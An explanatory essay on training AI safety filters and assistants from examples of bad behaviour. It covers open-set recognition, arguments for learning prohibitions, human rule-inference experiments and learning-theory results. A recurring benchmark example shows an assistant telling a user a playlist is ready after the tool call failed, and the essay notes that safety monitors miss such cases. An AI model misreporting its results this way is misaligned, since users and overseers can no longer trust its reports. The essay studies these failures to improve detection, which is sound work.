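# Can AI Systems Learn the Limits of Acceptable Behavior from Examples of Bad Behavior?

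## What it means to learn a limit from bad examples

Developers teach AI systems limits largely by showing them examples of behavior that crosses those limits. They collect examples such as requests for weapons instructions, hateful replies and leaked home addresses, label them unacceptable, and train on the labels. Sometimes they train the assistant itself, but often they train a safety filter, a separate model that judges whether a request, a reply or a whole conversation is harmful. In both cases, they hope the system will learn a general limit from particular violations. This is difficult because the system will have to judge kinds of cases it wasn't trained on, a problem classifiers had before chatbots existed.

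A bad example is a case that someone has labeled unacceptable. A good example is a case labeled acceptable, or a demonstration of what to do. Researchers often call these "negative" and "positive" examples instead, but which is which varies between fields. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open safety filters, a positive example is a safe prompt. In most work on detection, a positive example is a case of what is being detected, which for a safety filter is harm.

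### A filter meets a false report

A user asks an assistant to make a playlist called "Gym Beats" with three songs. The assistant calls the playlist tool and gets an error, but tells the user that the playlist is ready. This conversation comes from a benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which was built to study failures that a filter's developers had not foreseen. A human reader sees the problem at once, but the filter the researchers trained caught fewer than one in a hundred conversations of this type.

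The reason is that tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe". At least two rules fit such data perfectly: conversations with tool calls are safe, or conversations are safe when the assistant reports the tool's results truthfully. No training example distinguishes between these rules, so the labels don't steer the filter toward the one its developers would have wanted.

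Deployed filters train on far more data than this one did, but their categories also leave things out. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page lists fourteen kinds of unsafe content for its Llama Guard filter. The list includes indiscriminate weapons, hate and abuse of code interpreters, but not misreporting the result of a tool call. The filter's only outputs are "safe" and "unsafe", so it has no label for a case unlike anything in its training. Qwen3Guard has a broad category, "unethical acts", which a person might well apply to such misreporting. It also has a third label, "controversial", but that label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, not for unfamiliar content.

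A filter should flag the playlist conversation. But a filter that flags whatever is unfamiliar would also flag the first harmless joke in Swahili it received.

A new instance of a known harm is different from a new kind of harm. A request for bomb-making instructions in fresh words is a new instance. A request to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, written in a letter-substitution code, is arguably also a new instance, because only its form is unfamiliar. The false playlist report is a new kind of harm. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for images, between classes absent from training and other forms of distribution shift (any difference between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use). Whether a harm counts as new in kind depends on how the categories are drawn. If the taxonomy had included "dishonesty", with varied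 examples, the playlist case might count as another instance of it.

### Four set-ups and their default rules

Open space is the region of possible inputs far from every training example. A system's default rule is to either permit or block inputs there, and it has such a rule even if nobody planned one. The rule depends a good deal on the examples its developer had.

When a developer has only bad examples, the crudest method is to block a list of forbidden phrases, and a subtler one is to measure how closely an input resembles known harms. The natural default is to permit an input, since only resemblance to a known harm counts against it. That holds only if the method measures resemblance and has a cutoff below which an input no longer counts as similar. A classifier that looks for differences between two groups has no second group for comparison, so it may rely on anything the harms happen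 to share.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment close to this set-up. The researchers trained a filter on harmful requests and on safe requests containing a harm-related word, but left out ordinary harmless text. The filter gave 7 to 11% of ordinary prompts a harm score near the maximum. This pushed the threshold for flagging up to 0.9995, at which the filter caught only 40% of harmful cases. So ordinary harmless examples do much to determine where a harm category ends.

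Safety filters are usually trained on both bad examples and plenty of harmless data. Qwen3Guard was trained on more than 1.19 million safe and unsafe samples. Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a corpus of about 1.26 million prompts in which every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The corpus also includes everyday harmless prompts. The counterparts teach the filter not to flag a prompt just because it contains a word like "malware", and the everyday prompts reduce false alarms on traffic unrelated to harm.

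Training gives such a filter a boundary between safe and unsafe that extends to inputs unlike its training examples. Nobody writes a default rule for these inputs, so each gets the label of whichever side it falls on. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, that label was often "safe". Their filter was right to flag none of 500 harmless conversations that they had machine-translated into Swahili, but it wrongly passed nearly all the false tool reports. The mix of training data also shifts the boundary. The Qwen Team found that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1 moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

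A developer can change the default by adding a novelty detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is without judging whether it is harmful. One of the detectors that Feng and colleagues tried uses Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of the safe training conversations, relative to their usual spread. The combined system with this detector flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations, so the default had changed from permit to block, at least for Swahili. Adding twenty Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the figure to 7.6%, which suggests that the false alarms from a blocking default can be easy to fix once someone has noticed them.

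When a system learns only from good examples, the natural default is to block anything unlike them. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts, with no harmful ones, and flagged any prompt that differed markedly from the safe ones. They argue that developers cannot list every threat in advance, and that adversarial prompts have to depart from ordinary language to work.

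The remaining set-up has no separate filter. A developer starts from a pretrained model, which can already continue almost any text, and penalizes its bad outputs to make them less likely. The penalties can come from people or from a filter used during training; the Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard as a feedback signal for training a model this way. In open space, the model's default is whatever its earlier training made likely, adjusted to the extent that the penalties generalize there. If the filter that supplies the penalties passes the false playlist report, the model receives no penalty for it.

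### Open-set recognition and open space risk

In computer vision, the general problem is called open-set recognition. Test cases may belong to classes absent from training, and the classifier should recognize them as unknown. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition. One of its examples is a biologist's recognizer for a single species of fish, which must reject every other object the camera might capture. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of inputs among the classes it knows, a fault that *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) discusses as "over-occupied space". Such a classifier can label a raccoon as a dog because the region it assigns to dogs has no outer limit.

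One-class learning is the narrower task of learning the extent of one class from examples of that class alone. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, describe the two popular methods. Support vector data description encloses the training examples in the smallest possible sphere. The one-class support vector machine separates them from the origin of the feature space by the widest possible margin. A filter built only from good examples is a one-class learner, as is a filter built only from bad examples if it models the extent of the harmful class.

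An ordinary classifier can't reliably screen out unknown inputs by rejecting those it is uncertain about. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* explains that unknown inputs need not look uncertain. A linear classifier's score grows with distance from its boundary, so an input far from everything in the training data can get the most confident score of all. Bendale and Boult (2014) note in *Towards Open World Recognition* that rejecting cases near the boundary of a linear classifier therefore does not control the risk from open space, the region far from the training data.

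To state that risk, let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier assigns input $x$ to the known class, and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and let $O$ be the open space within it. Bendale and Boult make "far" precise by drawing a small ball of radius $r$ around each training example of the class; $O$ is everything in $S_o$ outside those balls. Open space risk is then

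$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

In words: of all the territory that the classifier assigns to the known class, what share lies far from any example of it? A classifier can get this to zero by claiming only the immediate surroundings of its training examples, but then it may hardly generalize at all. So Scheirer and colleagues add the error on the training data, $R_E$, and look for the $f$ that minimizes the sum:

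$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f).$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets how heavily training error counts. The larger it is, the more readily the classifier expands the region it covers when doing so helps it fit its examples.

The formula measures a region's volume, not how often users visit it, so a large region that no user ever visits counts for more than a small one with heavy traffic. Scheirer and colleagues offer the formula as one theoretical possibility among several, partly because nobody knows how often the unknown classes will appear.

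For safety work, the most important thing about open space risk is that minimizing it has opposite effects depending on which class is known. If the known class is "harmful" and it spreads too far, the system blocks harmless inputs, whereas an "acceptable" class that spreads too far lets harm through. Keeping a tight boundary around known harms therefore reduces false alarms but makes a filter worse at catching new kinds of harm.

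### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a system catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags or refuses. When the case is a request, this error is called over-refusal. Most filters give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that the developer picks, and each threshold gives a pair of recall and false alarm rate. Here are three such pairs for an invented filter tested on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases.

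| Threshold | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 990 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 920 | 80% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 250 | 750 | 95% | 25% |

The bottom row gives the "false alarm rate at 95% recall", which is 25%. Ganguly and colleagues report this measure, the share of safe prompts a filter flags by mistake when it is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. Feng and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the filter flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations, and then measure recall, which would be 30% for the invented filter.

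AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (ties count half), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. If we join the three points above with straight lines and extend them to the corners of the plot, the AUROC is 0.92.

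That sounds excellent for a filter that misses 70 harms in 100 at a false alarm rate of 1%. Real filters show the same gap. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 0.30 at a 1% false alarm rate. AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, since few services could stand to refuse a quarter of their harmless traffic. (Even 1% can be a lot where real harm is rare.)

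All these numbers also depend on what is in the test set. High recall on known kinds of harm implies little about recall on unseen harms, those with no example in the training data. Similarly, a low false alarm rate on familiar conversations implies little about the rate on unfamiliar ones. At the same threshold, Feng and colleagues' combined system had a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar conversations and 98.4% on Swahili ones.

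### A worked example on a flat map

In a simplified example, two numbers describe every input, so inputs are points on a square map running from 0 to 10 in each direction. Known harms fill a disc of radius 1 around (3, 3), and ordinary harmless inputs fill a disc of the same size around (7, 3). The two training sets come from these discs. They contain neither the unseen harms, which fill a disc around (7, 8), nor some unfamiliar but harmless inputs around (3, 8). A point counts as near the training data if it lies within half a unit of an example, so each training disc has a "near" zone of radius 1.5.

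A one-class learner trained only on bad examples draws a circle of radius 1.5 around (3, 3) and blocks everything inside it. The circle catches the known harms and raises no false alarms, but it misses every unseen harm. Widening it would block every ordinary harmless input before catching any unseen harm. At radius 3, the circle touches the disc of ordinary harmless inputs, and 75% of the area it blocks is empty. At radius 5, it covers every ordinary harmless input, and it reaches the first unseen harm only at about 5.4.

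Trained on both bad and harmless examples, a standard linear classifier draws a vertical line midway between the two discs and blocks everything to the left. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but it passes the unseen harms, which lie to the right of the line, and blocks the unfamiliar harmless inputs, which lie to the left. If those two groups swapped positions, both errors would disappear with the same training data. The region it labels harmless covers half the map, or 50 square units. Only about 7 of those are near a harmless example, so the region's open space risk is 86%.

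With good examples alone, the learner draws a circle of radius 1.5 around (7, 3) and blocks everything outside it. This blocks the known harms, which it never trained on, and the unseen ones, but also all the unfamiliar harmless inputs. If the developer enlarges the circle to admit more of those harmless inputs, it starts admitting known harms beyond radius 3 and unseen harms beyond radius 4.

| Training data | Known harms | Ordinary harmless | Unseen harms | Unfamiliar harmless |
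|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples alone | blocked | passed | passed (error) | passed |
| Bad and harmless examples | blocked | passed | passed (error) | blocked (error) |
| Good examples alone | blocked | passed | blocked | blocked (error) |

A pretrained model with penalized outputs does not fit on this map, because it produces outputs where the other three sort inputs.

The outcome depends heavily on where the unseen harms lie. The example assumed they were in open space, but they might be close to known harms. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a filter trained without any prompts on certain risk topics. On three topics out of four, it did about as well as a filter that had trained on them. That result corresponds to an unseen harm around (3, 4) on the map, and all three methods would block most of it.

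The unseen harms might instead lie among the harmless inputs. The false playlist report is short, cheerful and on topic, and except for one line of error message it looks like thousands of honest conversations. If it falls at (7, 3), all three methods allow it, including the one that blocks by default. Blocking by default helps only with harms that look unusual in the features the system measures.

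## The argument that prohibitions are easier to learn than preferences

A filter that learns known harms and permits everything else will miss the harms that nobody listed. That would matter less if developers could, with enough effort, list nearly every serious harm. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that something close to this is possible. It is a position paper that offers a theory and some predictions but no new experiments.

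Cheng starts from a common way of training assistants, in which people compare two responses and say which is better. Their judgment depends on who is asking and why, since an explanation that suits a beginner may be too long for an expert. It also combines qualities such as accuracy, tone and length, and the right amount of one depends on the others. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture such preferences. A model trained on these comparisons learns surface features that accompany approval, especially agreement with the user, and Cheng thinks more preference data can't fix this.

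Cheng considers "what is wrong with this response?" a much easier question than what users prefer. In Cheng's view, a prohibition either applies or doesn't, its validity doesn't depend on other prohibitions, and people can check it without knowing everything else users want. Cheng also considers prohibitions stable, since a false statement doesn't become true in another context. Examples include factual errors, contradictions, malware and leaks of private information.

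Each prohibition permanently removes a region from the space of possible responses, so the permitted space can only shrink. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, any remaining response is approximately acceptable. The model doesn't have to learn which response is best, because pretraining has already made it competent enough to write something decent within the permitted space. Cheng states the claim informally, without a proof or an estimate of how many prohibitions are enough, and uses it to explain why several training methods that penalize bad outputs work well.

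Cheng admits that helpfulness, creativity and a fitting tone may be hard to teach through prohibitions. Developers would still use preferences to teach those, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

The paper traces the asymmetry to the philosopher of science Karl Popper. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no number of confirming cases proves it. Similarly, one harmful output shows that a model isn't perfectly safe. But Cheng's conclusion that *every* response left in the permitted space is roughly acceptable is itself a universal claim. By Popper's logic, one harmful response in that space would refute it, and no finite number of bad examples could prove it. So the appeal to Popper seems to count against the conclusion at least as much as for it.

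Cheng also borrows the essayist Nassim Taleb's line that a chess grandmaster usually wins by not losing. Chess is an awkward example, though, because a move that loses in one position may win in another, so a player can't learn bad moves as a list of prohibitions that hold in every position. Also, a player who only avoided losing moves could be sure of no more than a draw.

### Do prohibitions stand alone?

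Suppose an assistant handles messages for a counseling service, and a client writes that he is going to kill a named coworker. One rule forbids revealing what clients say. Another forbids leaving someone in danger without a warning. Each rule is clear by itself, but together they forbid both warning the coworker and not warning him. The developer has to write an exception into one of the rules, for example by allowing disclosure when there is a serious threat to life. That exception expands the permitted space, because it allows a disclosure that the privacy rule used to forbid.

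One detailed proposal for AI safety takes its prohibitions from law. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that every AI system should respect a minimal set of negative human rights. A negative right protects its holder from interference, such as killing, torture or damage to property, while a positive right entitles its holder to something, such as education. They choose negative rights partly because countries already agree on many of them. Courts or similar bodies would decide what counts as a violation. An AI system would learn to predict those decisions and would drop any plan that carried too great a risk of violation.

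Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal shares Cheng's strategy of learning what to avoid, but it describes prohibitions differently. They say that the vast majority of human rights are principles that courts have to balance. When free speech conflicts with privacy, nobody can say in advance which takes precedence, because it depends on the circumstances. They give the right not to be tortured as a rare exception that is never balanced against other rights. Even a plain rule against killing has an exception for self-defense, which permits some acts that the rule alone would forbid.

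Nor are their prohibitions all-or-nothing in practice. Almost any action carries a tiny risk of violating someone's rights, so a system that refused all risk could do nothing. They propose a penalty that depends on a tolerable level of risk. Let $R_{\max}$ be the most reward that the system can earn from its task, and let $p$ be the probability of a violation at which the right should always win. The penalty for a violation is then $R_{\max}/p$. A plan with probability $p$ of violating the right has an expected penalty of

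$$p \times \frac{R_{\max}}{p} = R_{\max},$$

which cancels everything the plan could gain. If the greatest reward is 10 and $p$ is one in a thousand, the penalty is 10,000. Below that level of risk the penalty still discourages a plan, but a good enough reward can outweigh it.

Cheng could reply that a prohibition with its exceptions written in is still discrete, because "don't reveal private information unless a life is in danger" either applies or doesn't. That's fair, but whoever checks it now has to judge how serious the danger is, so the prohibition depends on context and on the value of something other than privacy. This problem is much smaller for some of Cheng's other examples, such as self-contradiction, because a duty to warn doesn't affect whether a response contradicts itself.

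A prohibition can also be easy to check and still be missing from the list. Anyone could check the false playlist report against the error message, but the filter's training data had no such cases. A finite list may always be incomplete. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect theirs to grow, and mention a proposed right to mental security, which would include a right not to be lied to by AI systems.

### What the shrinking space leaves

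A small example makes it possible to count what prohibitions remove. Suppose that 20 yes/no features describe every possible response, which makes $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 cases. A rule forbids any response with "yes" on three particular features, say that it gives instructions, concerns explosives and includes quantities. That removes one eighth of the space, or 131,072 cases, whatever the other 17 features are. Another such rule on three different features removes an eighth of what is left. Six rules on separate features leave

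$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^6 \approx 0.449$$

of the space, or 470,596 cases.

The six rules do shrink the space, as Cheng says, but this can raise or lower the concentration of unlisted harm in what remains, depending on how that harm relates to the listed ones. Suppose an unlisted harm consists of every case with "no" on three particular features, one from each of the first three rules. (Harms of omission might look like this, such as a medical answer with no warning, no dosage limit and no advice to see a doctor.) Before the rules, this harm made up 12.5% of all cases. Afterwards it makes up 87,808 of the remaining 470,596, or 18.7%, because the rules removed only cases with several "yes" answers and so made "no" answers more common. If the harm had required "yes" on the same three features, its share would have fallen to 7.9%.

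Those percentages are calculated as if every remaining case were equally likely, but a language model produces some kinds of text much more often than others. Cheng relies on this difference, reasoning that a pretrained model will mostly produce ordinary, competent text and that, if such text is harmless, it hardly matters what else the prohibitions allow. The argument then depends as much on what the model tends to write as on the prohibitions. The model learned those tendencies from text that people wrote, which is closer to learning from good examples than from bad ones.

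The habits may also fail when a system searches hard for the best way to reach a goal. Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss this as the nearest unblocked strategy problem, a term from the AI safety literature. If a constraint blocks the system's best plan for achieving its goal, the system may choose the most similar plan that the constraint doesn't literally cover, even if that plan violates the constraint's purpose. Such a system tends to choose plans just outside the forbidden regions, where unlisted variants of known harms are most likely to be. Partly for this reason, they prefer general values to narrow technical constraints and want respect for rights to be part of the system's goal. They still regard the problem as open.

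### Stated rules and single examples

The six rules removed so many responses because someone stated them. A stated rule covers every case that fits its wording, including cases nobody has thought of. A bad example removes only one response out of 1,048,576 unless the learner generalizes, and the label "unacceptable" doesn't show which features made the response unacceptable.

Suppose the learner knows that the harm consists of a particular combination of three features, but not which three. Any three of the example's 20 features could matter, which leaves 1,140 candidate rules. More examples of the same harm narrow these down quickly, provided the irrelevant features vary at random. After six examples, about three candidates remain on average, including the right one, and after eleven, usually only the right one remains. This supports learning from bad examples, at least where the harm is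 known and the learner is right about the form a rule takes.

Suppose all the examples happen to be in English. Four candidates will fit them, however many examples there are. One is the right rule, and each of the other three replaces one of the right rule's features with "is in English". A learner that settles on one of those three will miss the harm in every other language and will also flag some harmless English text. The learner also could not learn about a different kind of harm from any number of examples of this one.

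Cheng's argument moves between the two kinds of learning. The four properties describe stated prohibitions such as "do not fabricate citations", but much of the evidence comes from methods that train a model on individual bad outputs, from which it must infer the prohibition. The rule "do not contradict established facts" arguably covers the false playlist report, but a thousand wrong answers about capital cities alone may well not.

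In their negative-rights proposal, Bajgar and Horenovsky would train AI systems on both the text of laws and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They think statutes alone are too abstract, and that there may be too few suitable cases to learn from cases alone. Courts sometimes find that nobody's rights were violated, so a system that learns from their decisions would be trained on examples of acceptable behavior as well as bad behavior.

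People can learn a rule from a single violation, but only by adding their own assumptions. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss a 2016 experiment by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues in which participants saw one example of someone breaking an unknown rule by intentionally causing an outcome. From this, participants inferred a rule against causing the outcome but not against allowing it to happen. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the same line of work, argues that this caution is rational because it is best not to generalize a new concept too far. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire the narrow reading through experience, since most rules they learn prohibit acts and they come to expect the same of new rules. A learner with this expectation raises few false alarms about omissions, but doesn't recognize harm by omission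 unless someone teaches it separately.

### What people infer about unlisted acts

A learner that has understood every rule correctly still has to decide how to treat acts the rules don't mention. Philosophers call a principle for deciding this a closure principle. It does for a person what a default rule does for a filter. The principle of natural liberty permits whatever the rules don't forbid, and the principle of residual prohibition forbids whatever they don't permit.

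In a series of experiments reported in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) found that people who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, the principle that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. People who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, the principle that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) reports the same pattern across several experiments. It also reports a lean toward natural liberty, since people who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that unlisted acts were allowed.

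Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the basic design with 80 adults. The participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, and a rule book for mice that "has only two rules". Half were told that the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and half that the rules forbade it. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. A further 103 children aged four to six heard a simpler version with yes-or-no questions.

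| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' mean rating of a visit to the green barn (1–6) | Children who called the visit okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit them | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

The adults who learned permissions and those who learned prohibitions came to opposite conclusions about the same visit to the same barn. The usual explanation is that learners assume the teacher is helpful and knowledgeable. They reason that the green barn is probably allowed if the teacher forbade two others without mentioning it, and probably forbidden if the teacher allowed two others without mentioning it. They infer this from the teacher's choice of what to mention, not from the content of the prohibitions.

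The children's answers varied more. In the prohibition group, older children were more likely than younger ones to call the green barn okay. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a similar study with 115 adults and 120 children, found that children who learned prohibitions stayed restrictive about unlisted acts until age five. This suggests that people come to infer natural liberty from prohibitions as they grow up.

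The experiments give Cheng some support, since adults treat a list of prohibitions as permission for the rest. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Participants knew the list was complete because they were told the rule book had only two rules, and nothing about a green barn suggests danger. The collection of bad examples behind a safety filter isn't guaranteed to be complete. Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to infer that an unlisted act was allowed when it was potentially harmful, and those are the acts that matter for safety.

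A system that learns prohibitions can either allow or block unfamiliar actions by default. Bajgar and Horenovsky want a system to respond to uncertainty about whether a plan is permissible by choosing a plan it is confident about, doing nothing where that is safe, or asking a person. Their system would learn mainly what to avoid but would still be cautious in unfamiliar situations. Like any blocking default, this helps only with harms that the system finds unfamiliar.

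### The objection from "Positive Alignment"

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that even if a model avoids every serious harm its developer has listed, much of its behavior is still undecided. They picture an AI system's possible behavior as a landscape with basins that the system can fall into, such as manipulation or biased treatment. Rules and safety training push the system away from those basins but not toward anything in particular, so it ends up somewhere in a large region of behavior that is merely "not unsafe". An assistant in that region might break no rule and still flatter or distract its users in ways that harm them over years of use.

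They concede that it is easier to specify what a model should not do than to define a good life across cultures, and that people can agree more broadly on prohibitions. But they doubt that people agree on all of them. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but a model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently even though many people see an ethical problem with that. A list of harms contains judgments about what matters, and developers can easily overlook this when they call the list "safety".

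Cheng can accept much of this. The paper leaves helpfulness and tone to preference learning, so it doesn't need prohibitions to produce excellent assistants. Bajgar and Horenovsky likewise say that constraints need a positive goal to go with them. In their example, a robot's goal is to keep a house clean, and the constraints stop it from getting rid of the inhabitants to do so. They also warn that much of AI's value could be lost if systems go right up to the limits of what rights allow. The remaining disagreement is mostly about matters other than quality.

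Flattery is harder to divide up this way. Cheng blames it on preference training and would train models on what people reject. But someone who dislikes being contradicted may reject a correct answer as readily as they prefer a flattering one, so training on rejections may not remove the bias. Cheng could instead prohibit models from agreeing with false claims. Laukkonen and colleagues would call that "whack-a-mole", because developers add each prohibition only after they notice the problem, sometimes after it has done damage.

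Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that developers will find it harder to list harms as AI systems become more capable and act more independently. This directly affects safety, the part of the problem that Cheng assigns to prohibitions. They expect positive goals to generalize to situations that no specific prohibition covers. This is more a hope than a finding, since a model that has learned what is good from examples must also extend it to unfamiliar cases.

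Cheng's best reply is probably to make the prohibitions broader. "Do not deceive the user" covers the playlist report, invented citations and many tricks that nobody has thought of. But a rule that broad is less discrete and harder to check. It is unclear, for example, whether a comforting half-truth to a frightened patient counts as deception. Broader prohibitions are therefore more likely to cover unseen harms, but they are further from having Cheng's four properties.

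## What learning theory proves about one-sided examples

How far to extend a prohibition beyond its examples is an old problem in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data. Much of it concerns learners that see examples from only one side of a boundary, such as a filter trained only on bad examples. Some results are impossibility proofs, and others are guarantees with exact numbers. They differ mainly in what they assume about the possible shapes of the harmful set and about who picks the examples.

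### Gold's game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a model of learning called identification in the limit. The learner knows a family of candidate sets, one of which is the target. An adversary, who makes the task as hard as the rules allow, shows the learner members of the target one at a time. The adversary may choose any order and repeat members, but must eventually show every member. After each example the learner guesses which set is the target, without being told whether it is right. It succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes, even if it can't tell that it has reached that point.

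Gold's best-known result, stated in lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, is that no learner can do this for a family that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

Suppose the family contains every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. The adversary first shows the number 1 repeatedly. The target could be {1}, so a successful learner must eventually guess {1}. Once it does, the adversary adds 2 and repeats both numbers until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current set, the adversary keeps repeating the same numbers, and the learner fails on a finite set. If the learner always guesses the current set eventually, every whole number appears. The target is then the set of all whole numbers, but the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right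 answer. The proof puts no limit on the learner's memory or computing power, so the result applies to bigger models too.

A learner never finds out that its guess is too large, because every later example fits it. If the guess is too small, the learner eventually sees a member that the guess leaves out, which refutes it.

None of this depends on what the numbers stand for, so they can stand for prompts, and the target can be the set of harmful ones. The family might contain every finite list of prompts, plus one open-ended category such as all requests for help with poisoning someone. A learner that sees only bad examples can't succeed on every set in this family. If it guesses the whole category when only a finite list is harmful, it blocks harmless prompts, and no bad example will reveal the mistake. Conversely, if a learner sees only good examples and its idea of "acceptable" is too broad,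 it lets harmful prompts through, and no good example will reveal that.

Labeled examples from both sides remove the obstacle. The learner numbers the candidate rules and always guesses the first one that fits every label so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the target, and each is ruled out when a case on which it disagrees with the target appears with its label, so the learner eventually settles on the target. This works for every countable family, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which includes any family of rules that people could write down. But the guarantee requires every possible case to appear with its label eventually, and no real training set comes close to that.

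Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families a learner can identify from one-sided examples. As *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates her condition, every set in the family needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller set in the family contains. After seeing the tell-tale, the learner can guess that set without going too broad. In the family above, the infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite group of its members is itself a smaller set in the family.

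Examples that are all in English, like those in the previous section, aren't a tell-tale for a harm if the family also contains the narrower category "the same harm, in English". Adding one German example would rule out that category, but not "the same harm, in English or German". Whether a few examples are enough depends on which narrower categories the learner considers possible.

### Detecting false outputs

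*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's framework to a detector that has to decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. The adversary picks $K$, the set of true statements, from a known countable family of sets, and $G$, the set of statements the model can produce. At each step the detector receives one more true statement and can check whether particular statements belong to $G$. It then outputs whether $G$ is contained in $K$, and it succeeds if its answers are all right from some point on.

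In their example the "statements" are whole numbers, and each candidate for $K$ consists of all the multiples of some number $i$. Suppose $K$ is the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 makes no errors, while one that produces the multiples of 3 does, starting with 3 itself. The detector sees only even numbers and has to reach the right verdict on either model. It can do this by computing the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far, which is 2 from the moment 2 appears, if not sooner. Then it checks more and more of the model's outputs for odd numbers. (Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector exists for this family. That appears to be a slip, since {i} is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$.)

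Their main theorem is that detection from true statements alone is possible for exactly those families that a learner can identify from true statements alone. One direction is easy, because a learner that has identified $K$ can check the model's outputs against it. For the other direction, a learner can use a detector to identify $K$ by running it on each candidate set as if that set were the model's output. The examples eventually eliminate any candidate that leaves out part of $K$, and the detector eliminates any candidate that contains anything outside $K$. The first candidate to survive both tests is $K$. A detector that worked for every family would therefore let a learner identify every family from true statements alone, which Gold proved impossible.

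With labeled examples of both true and false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable family. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But their detector only checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labeled false so far, and reports an error if it can. It never uses the true statements, so bad examples alone are enough in this game, whereas good examples alone generally aren't.

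The blacklist doesn't generalize at all, so this result supports learning from bad examples less strongly than it seems to. The blacklist works because every false statement eventually appears with its label. If the first false statement the model can produce is the billionth in the sequence, the detector wrongly clears the model until then. Cheng's claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable responses also holds here, provided the prohibitions cover every harm the model could produce.

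### Generating text while avoiding harm

A system that writes text should have an easier task than a detector, because it can stick to what it is fairly sure of. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved this in 2024. For any target set from a countable family of infinite sets, a learner that sees only members of the target can reach a point after which it always produces new members. Roughly, it picks from the smallest candidate set that still fits the examples. Even if that set is only part of the target, all its members belong to the target, so the learner never has to identify the target.

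*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful set to this game. The adversary picks a set $K$ of valid strings from one family and a set $H$ of harmful strings from another, and the two may overlap. The adversary shows the learner members of both sets, each labeled with the set it comes from. The learner must eventually produce only new strings that are in $K$ but not in $H$. If only finitely many strings are in $K$ but not in $H$, the learner must eventually output a special symbol instead.

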